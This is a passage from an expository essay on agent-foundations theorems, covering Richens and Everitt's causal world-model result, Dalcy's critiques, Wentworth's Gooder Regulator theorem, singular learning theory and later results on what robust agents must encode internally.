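Dalcy raises a separate doubt about masking, which hides some of the inputs to the agent's decision. The proof needs masking because the questioner must be able to impose any conditions that would change the decision, and those conditions might contradict something the agent can see. Richens and Everitt count masking as a local intervention. Dalcy disagrees, because masking removes an arrow into the decision, whereas a local intervention only changes a variable's value.

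Fixing the hidden input at a constant value can have effects that masking would not. If a forecast also affects how many people take the bus, fixing it at "wet" changes the crowding as well as what the agent knows, while masking it would leave the crowding unchanged. Dalcy is right on this point, since masking does not fit the paper's definition of a local intervention and the paper includes it only by stipulation. The proof still holds, but the agent has to be robust to more than local interventions. Dalcy thinks this extra requirement is fairly reasonable if the questioner controls what the agent reads.

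### An agent that is told about every change

In the umbrella problem, the agent sees nothing, yet it responds to q. Dalcy objects that real agents learn about changes through sense organs, which are part of the world and subject to the same interference. A policy oracle in effect has an extra sense organ that sits outside the causal graph and detects interventions directly.

One of the paper's authors agreed, in a comment on Dalcy's summary, that this is unnatural. The author's answer, also given in a footnote to the paper, is that adapting to a change without being told about it is strictly harder. If an agent can keep its regret low using only its senses, the questioner can treat it as an oracle that ignores what it is told, so the theorem applies to it as well.

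The logic is valid, but hardly any agents meet the theorem's conditions. Regret compares the agent with the best policy for the intervention in force. Someone who has no inputs and is not told about the intervention must behave the same whether the weather is always dry or always wet. The best they can do is take the umbrella three-quarters of the time, which gives a regret of 0.75 in both cases. The problem is general because domain dependence implies that there are two distributions with no best policy in common, and mixed interventions can produce both. An agent that uses the same policy in both cannot have zero regret in both.

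Better senses would help in practice, since someone who had watched the weather for a month could estimate how often it rains. But the theorem's interventions include masking, and its proof begins by hiding the agent's inputs, so an agent that relies on those inputs to detect changes will do badly. It could receive its evidence through another channel, such as a batch of data from the altered environment, but that channel would lie outside the graph, as Dalcy complained. The reply therefore does not extend the theorem to agents that have to discover changes themselves. A theorem about such agents would probably have to measure regret against the best policy available to an agent with the same senses.

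The theorem does fit agents that are told what has changed. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. The doctor has to make good decisions at once, without experimenting, and so needs to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes one way to handle changes that the planner isn't told about. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, models step-by-step decisions made without seeing the full state of the world. The planner treats the change as another unknown and keeps a joint probability distribution over possible states and changes. But it starts with a causal model, so the paper shows how such a model helps an agent adapt and does not show that adapting requires one.

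*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a similar result for agents that can pursue many goals, by varying the agent's goals instead of its environment. Dalcy's objection is weaker here because people routinely tell agents which goals to pursue.

### Decisions that change the environment

The unmediated-decision assumption allows tasks such as labelling images, but it rules out most control problems, in which each action changes the situation the agent faces next. Richens and Everitt expected that others could remove the assumption, because they thought it mainly simplified the proofs.

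A commenter on Dalcy's first note about the paper suggested dropping the assumption and settling for a weaker conclusion, that the questioner would recover a causal model of the variables that are upstream of utility but not downstream of the decision. One difficulty is that the questioner can no longer calculate B, the margin in the forced world, from the utility function alone, because B now depends on how the decision affects the environment, which the questioner does not know.

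In the umbrella problem, a second switching point solves this. Suppose the questioner does not know how much the agent gains or loses by taking the umbrella. They first mix forced rain with forced dry weather, and find that the agent starts taking the umbrella when the chance of rain reaches 25%. They already know that when untouched weather is mixed with forced dry weather, the agent switches at q = 5/6. The chance of rain there is 5/6 of the natural chance and must also equal 25%, so the natural chance is 0.3. The suggestion therefore works for a single yes-or-no variable, though the commenter did not offer a general proof.

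Dalcy expected the planned third post to relax one of the main assumptions "without much trouble" but did not say which one. The post did not yet appear on Dalcy's profile in late October 2025.

By then Matteo Ceriscioli and Karthika Mohan of Oregon State University were publishing a solution. Their early paper *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025) calls the unmediated-decision assumption unnecessary. Its example is a self-driving car, which affects traffic and how other people drive by changing which lanes are free. The workshop paper *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025) covers settings with several agents or a series of decisions.

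In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) prove that an agent which adapts to changes must have learned the causal model of its environment, even when its actions affect that environment. The main version appeared at NeurIPS. They also give an algorithm for extracting the model, which can use prior knowledge of the causal structure. Under certain conditions, a single robust agent is enough to recover the full model and work out the best policies for other agents in the same environment. They also apply their results to POMDPs.

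This goes further than the commenter's suggestion, which would have left out everything downstream of the decision. It also supports Richens and Everitt's view that the assumption was made mostly for convenience. But Ceriscioli and Mohan's algorithm queries optimal policy oracles, so it still depends on an agent that somehow knows about every intervention.

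## Is the recovered model inside the agent, and what would prove it?

If a questioner can reconstruct a causal network from an agent's choices, the agent must hold the information in that network in some form, because the questioner does not know the probabilities beforehand and must get them from the agent's answers. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens and colleagues add that an agent's policy depends on what happens inside it, so anything encoded in a neural network's policy must also be encoded in its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. Dalcy drew a similar conclusion in a first note on Richens and Everitt's paper, written earlier in 2024, before the October note discussed below. Dalcy argued that a robust agent must internally represent something equivalent to a causal model, because it can answer every causal question about the variables upstream of utility.

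Holding the information is a weak requirement, though. In the umbrella problem where someone leaves the weather alone with probability q and otherwise forces it to be dry, an agent could follow the single rule of taking the umbrella if q exceeds 5/6. The questioner can work out from this rule and the utilities that the natural chance of rain is 0.3, but the agent doesn't store that number and never estimates the chance of rain.

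The two agents would act differently if the utilities changed. Suppose carrying a lighter umbrella on a dry day lowers utility by only 0.5 instead of 1. An agent that knew the chance of rain could calculate that it should now take the umbrella whenever q exceeds 0.48. The rule-follower would still take it only when q exceeds 5/6. Richens and Everitt's theorem keeps the utility function fixed, so it cannot distinguish these two agents.

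### Why Dalcy does not call it a world model

In the illustrated summary of December 2024, Dalcy calls the paper's use of "world model" misleading. In Dalcy's strict sense of the term, an agent has a world model only if it consults that model in its own reasoning, and the theorem does not show that the agent consults the recovered network. Dalcy compares the result to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which lets an observer construct a utility function that the agent need not contain.

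Dalcy also points out that the recovered model depends on which variables the questioner picks. Suppose the questioner asks a person or a language model about health, with prompts such as "your dietary habits are set to X". The variables might include sodium intake, blood pressure, arterial stiffness and vascular inflammation, or they might be dietary habits, cardiovascular risk and life expectancy. The procedure would return a different causal network for each set. Dalcy argues that a genuine world model would have its own way of dividing up the world, whatever the questioner chose.

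The dependence on variables is the weaker of these two arguments. A doctor with one detailed model of the body could answer both sets of questions from it, so getting two networks doesn't rule out a single model behind them, only that either network is a direct copy of what is in the doctor's head. The argument about use is harder to answer, because the theorem also covers agents that have no model to consult.

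Dalcy still thinks the result is valuable as a way to find out which causal relations an agent implicitly believes hold among the questioner's variables. But the theorem recovers the true causal network from an agent that performs well, so using it to recover the beliefs of an agent that might be wrong requires an extra assumption. Richens and colleagues show that, in their own setting, a similar procedure recovers an agent's beliefs if the agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model. They acknowledge that this condition assumes the agent has a model.

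Part of the disagreement is about what "world model" means. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term surprisingly ambiguous and notes that people can view even a policy as implicitly containing a model of the world.

### How much structure each theorem gives the agent

Dalcy's first note praised Richens and Everitt's theorems as results about "the internal structure of agents". It said that Wentworth's Gooder Regulator theorem was not structural, because it only described inputs and outputs. Dalcy reversed both judgements in a note of 18 October 2024, while looking for ways to prove structural theorems and comparing how much inner structure the known theorems assume the agent has.

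Coherence arguments treat the agent as a single node that takes in lotteries and returns choices, so they give it no internal structure. The causal good regulator theorem also treats the agent as a single node, in this case a decision node in a causal network. Dalcy still accepted that such an agent must contain something equivalent to the network, but noted that this equivalent might play no part in producing the agent's output.

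The model in the original good regulator theorem is no richer. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970), Conant and Ashby consider a regulator that observes a system's state and chooses an action. The state and action together determine an outcome, and the regulator tries to minimise the outcome's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable it is. If the regulator sometimes brings about outcome A and sometimes outcome B in the same state, it could lower the entropy by always bringing about whichever is more common overall. The simplest optimal regulator therefore always responds to a given state in the same way, and Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system.

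This is a very weak sense of "model". A regulator that does the same thing in every state could qualify. A regulator could also lower entropy without succeeding, for example by letting a street fill with rubbish, which makes the street's condition more predictable. The paper has more than 1,700 citations, according to Harwood's *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024), but people dispute whether it proves what its title claims. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025) that artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks apparently without a model.

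Wentworth improved the theorem in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021). In what he calls a "little less silly" version, the regulator sees only evidence about the state and maximises expected utility. If two pieces of evidence imply the same probabilities for the state, the simplest optimal regulator responds to both in the same way. It acts as if it had worked out the probabilities and then discarded the evidence, but it need not do this. Harwood proves a matching result for regulators that minimise entropy in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*. He says that his version, Wentworth's and the original are all behavioural.

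### The Gooder Regulator's bottleneck

In the Gooder Regulator theorem, from the same post, the regulator has to store a summary of the evidence, M, before it learns its task. A second stage then chooses an action using only M and the task.

For example, suppose someone reads one of four weather reports in the morning and leaves a note for a partner. In the afternoon the partner learns whether the decision is about an umbrella or a picnic. The umbrella is worth taking if the chance of rain exceeds 30%, and the picnic is worth cancelling if it exceeds 60%.

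| Report | Chance of rain | Take the umbrella? | Cancel the picnic? | Shortest adequate note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | No | No | "1" |
| B | 40% | Yes | No | "2" |
| C | 40% | Yes | No | "2" |
| D | 80% | Yes | Yes | "3" |

If the partner only had to decide about the umbrella, a yes-or-no note would be enough. Because either decision might come up, the note needs three values, one for each chance of rain. Reports B and C can share a value because they imply the same chance.

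Wentworth proves this in general. If two pieces of evidence imply the same probabilities, the best action is the same in every task, so a regulator that stores as little as possible will not distinguish them. If they imply different probabilities, and the tasks are varied enough, the best action will differ in at least one task, so the regulator must distinguish them. M therefore matches the updated probabilities exactly, apart from how they are encoded. Dalcy's note describes the goal as minimizing entropy and M as a likelihood function. Wentworth's proof uses expected utility and updated probabilities instead, but the argument about structure is the same.

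The regulator must also use M, because M is the only route by which the evidence can affect the action. None of the single-node theorems can establish this. In effect, Wentworth proves a behavioural result about one part of the regulator, and because of how the parts are connected, it is also a result about the whole regulator's internal structure.

Dalcy's earlier judgement was still partly right. The theorem doesn't specify how the regulator works out what to store, so a lookup table from reports to notes would satisfy it. M summarizes beliefs about the system's present state and need not include causal knowledge.

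### Singular learning theory

Dalcy's remaining example in the October note is singular learning theory, the study of statistical models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. A setting is degenerate if some changes to it don't affect the predictions. For instance, doubling the weights in one layer of a simple two-layer neural network and halving those in the next can leave the output unchanged.

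Degenerate solutions take up more of the space of possible settings. Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, each between −1 and 1, and we want an error of at most 0.0001. If the error is a² + b², the acceptable settings form a disc with an area of about 0.0003. If the error is a², then b can take any value, and the acceptable settings form a strip with an area of 0.04, more than 100 times the area of the disc. In general, the volume of acceptable settings shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as the permitted error ε falls. The exponent λ, called the learning coefficient, is 1 for the disc and 1/2 for the strip. With enough data, a Bayesian learner puts most of its probability near solutions with a low λ.

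The theory can describe the inside of a system because it represents the system as a function with parameters. Dalcy thought that degeneracy might imply features such as modularity, but warned that the note's summary was imprecise enough to be almost misleading, partly because nobody had justified applying results about Bayesian learning to networks trained by gradient descent.

### Does the method assume its conclusion?

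Dalcy concluded that proving something about an agent's structure requires assuming more structure in the set-up. A lookup table can behave exactly like a planner, so a premise about behaviour alone cannot show which one is present. A proof also needs a premise about the agent's internals, even if it is only a limit on their size.

A proof that an agent contains a model is circular if it assumes the model. The Gooder Regulator theorem is circular about whether the bottleneck M exists, but not about what M contains. Assuming a bottleneck does not assume much, because any system that observes something now and acts on it later has to carry information forward. That bottleneck could store a single bit or a full copy of what the regulator observed. Wentworth derives what M contains by varying the tasks, which rules out the single bit, and penalizing storage, which rules out the full copy.

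Dalcy has not derived that the model M is a separate part of the agent. In an agent without a built-in division, only the agent's entire state is sure to carry all the information forward, and that is not a world model in Dalcy's sense. To show that the model is separate, a theorem would have to start with an agent whose parts could be arranged in many ways and prove that selection favours the arrangement in which the model is a separate part.

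A commenter on the October note favoured making more assumptions. They argued, for example, that an agent could store a utility function over all possible worlds by using some structure in the problem, although people conclude that this is impossible. The commenter added that the right assumptions are hard to find and that it is easy to oversimplify a problem until the result is useless.

### The theorems Dalcy wants

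The October note ends with what Dalcy called a five-minute attempt at a structural theorem. It replaces the single decision node with an unknown causal graph that has several inputs and outputs connected to the world. The claim to prove is that a low-regret agent's inner graph must be a simplified version of the world's graph. Dalcy expected the match to be closest near the inputs, outputs and utility, and to get worse further from them.

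The match between the graphs has to hold under interventions. If one state inside the agent stands for rain and another for wet roads, then forcing the "rain" state on should also turn on the "wet roads" state, just as real rain makes roads wet. This would be much better evidence of a working model than being able to reconstruct one from outside. But the claim needs a further condition, because a lookup table could have low regret without containing any such states.

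Researchers who study the insides of neural networks already run experiments of this kind. They learn to read something like the position on a game board from a network's activations, then alter the activations and check whether the network plays as if the board had changed. Richens and colleagues warn that this risks circular reasoning, because requiring sensible responses to such changes almost assumes a causal model. Their warning applies to a proof that takes those responses as a premise, but an experimenter observes the responses instead of assuming them. Dalcy's theorem would have to derive them from low regret.

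In another Shortform note, Dalcy proposes a way to measure how well a system can be simplified. The method is to find, for each number of nodes, the causal model that describes the system with the least error, and then plot that error against the number of nodes. A lower curve means that the system is more "abstractable". Dalcy expects the curves of natural systems to have sudden drops. Two pairs of people talking, for example, have natural descriptions with two nodes or four, but not three. Dalcy wants a theorem showing that selection for low regret across varied goals, or for fewer connections, pushes the curve down.

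Dalcy noticed a loophole in this definition. A single node can represent the joint state of the entire system, which gives zero error. For a system of ten on-off switches, this node would need 1,024 possible values. Dalcy suggested limiting the number of values or finding a better measure of complexity. Counting bits would not help, since the single node and the ten switches both need ten bits. Dalcy did not know how to prove the theorem but thought the proposal was closer to a well-defined mathematical problem.

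### Symmetry in the data

The September 2025 note on symmetry by Dalcy uses the model p(x|θ) ∝ exp(θ·T(x)), where T(x) is a fixed list of features. Suppose a transformation g leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, and transforming x multiplies the features by a matrix ρ(g). If the parameters θ* fit the data perfectly, then

p(x|θ*) = p(gx|θ*) ∝ exp(θ*·ρ(g)T(x)) = exp(ρ(g)ᵀθ*·T(x)),

so the parameters ρ(g)ᵀθ* fit equally well. The underlying idea is that a change in the parameters can imitate a change in the input. Dalcy's illustration is a disturbance in someone's visual cortex that has the same effect as a slight shift in the colours of the world.

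The algebra is correct, but the two sets of parameters may be identical. Suppose the features are x and x² and the data are symmetric about zero. Reversing the sign of x reverses the sign of its parameter, but that parameter is zero because the data are symmetric, so the parameters don't change. In models of this form, different parameters give the same predictions only if the features are redundant, and then they do so for any data. The toy model therefore does not show that symmetric data cause degeneracy.

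The idea does work in some layered models. Suppose a model predicts y as a(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), and rotating the inputs leaves the data unchanged. The best prediction of this form is then zero, which the model can make by setting a = 0. Rotating w then has no effect on the predictions, although it would if a were not zero. Dalcy suggested a more realistic version in which the features also depend on parameters, so that learning could favour features that share the data's symmetry. Proving this would establish something about a network's internal structure, but not yet that the network contains a world model.

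### What later theorems prove about the inside

Richens and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that sees the full state of its environment and receives multi-step goals. To find out how often an action works, a questioner asks the agent to choose between two goals for ten attempts at the action: succeed at most r times, or succeed more than r times. If the action works 30% of the time, the best choice switches from "more than r" to "at most r" when r reaches 3.

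Suppose the agent can handle goals of up to n steps, and always succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. If an action leads to some result with probability P, the error in the questioner's estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.3 and n = 101, the error is at most 0.065 for a perfect agent and 0.092 for one that succeeds half as often. So an agent that can handle long goals must encode accurate probabilities, even if it is fairly unreliable. In experiments with 20 states and five actions, the estimates were accurate on average even though the agents failed some goals completely.

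The theorem does not extend to agents that only pursue immediate results. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work but not how likely it is to work, and Richens and colleagues prove that one can infer nothing definite about the probabilities from the agent's choices.

Varying the goals excludes an agent like the umbrella rule-follower, which fails when its costs change, but not an agent that stores a separate rule for every goal. Richens and colleagues say they have shown that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else. Santiago Cifuentes's *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends their result to agents that randomise or cannot see everything.

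Nayebi comes closer to what Dalcy asked for by including a memory and letting the agent's choices depend on its history only through that memory. Suppose an agent sees the same grey sky on two days, but earlier reports make the chance of rain 80% on the first day and 20% on the second. If its memory is the same on both days, it has to bet the same way. Always betting on rain gives the best possible result on the first day but falls 75% short of the best possible result on the second, an average shortfall of 37.5%. Randomising gives the same average shortfall.

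Nayebi's theorem generalises this example. If an agent's memory often merges histories that call for opposite, confident bets, its average regret cannot be low. An agent with low enough regret must therefore keep such histories apart in its memory and act on the difference. This constrains the agent's internal state, even if the agent randomises and does badly on a few tasks.

However, a complete recording of everything the agent has seen would also keep the histories apart. Nayebi excludes extra detail by assuming that the memory stores only the distinctions that matter for confident bets, much as Wentworth assumes that storage carries a penalty. If two agents satisfy this assumption and have vanishing regret on the same tasks, their memories can differ only in how they encode those distinctions. Nayebi also proves what the paper calls informational modularity. If the tasks fall into separate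 groups, the memory must keep the distinctions that each group requires, but it could store them all in the same place.
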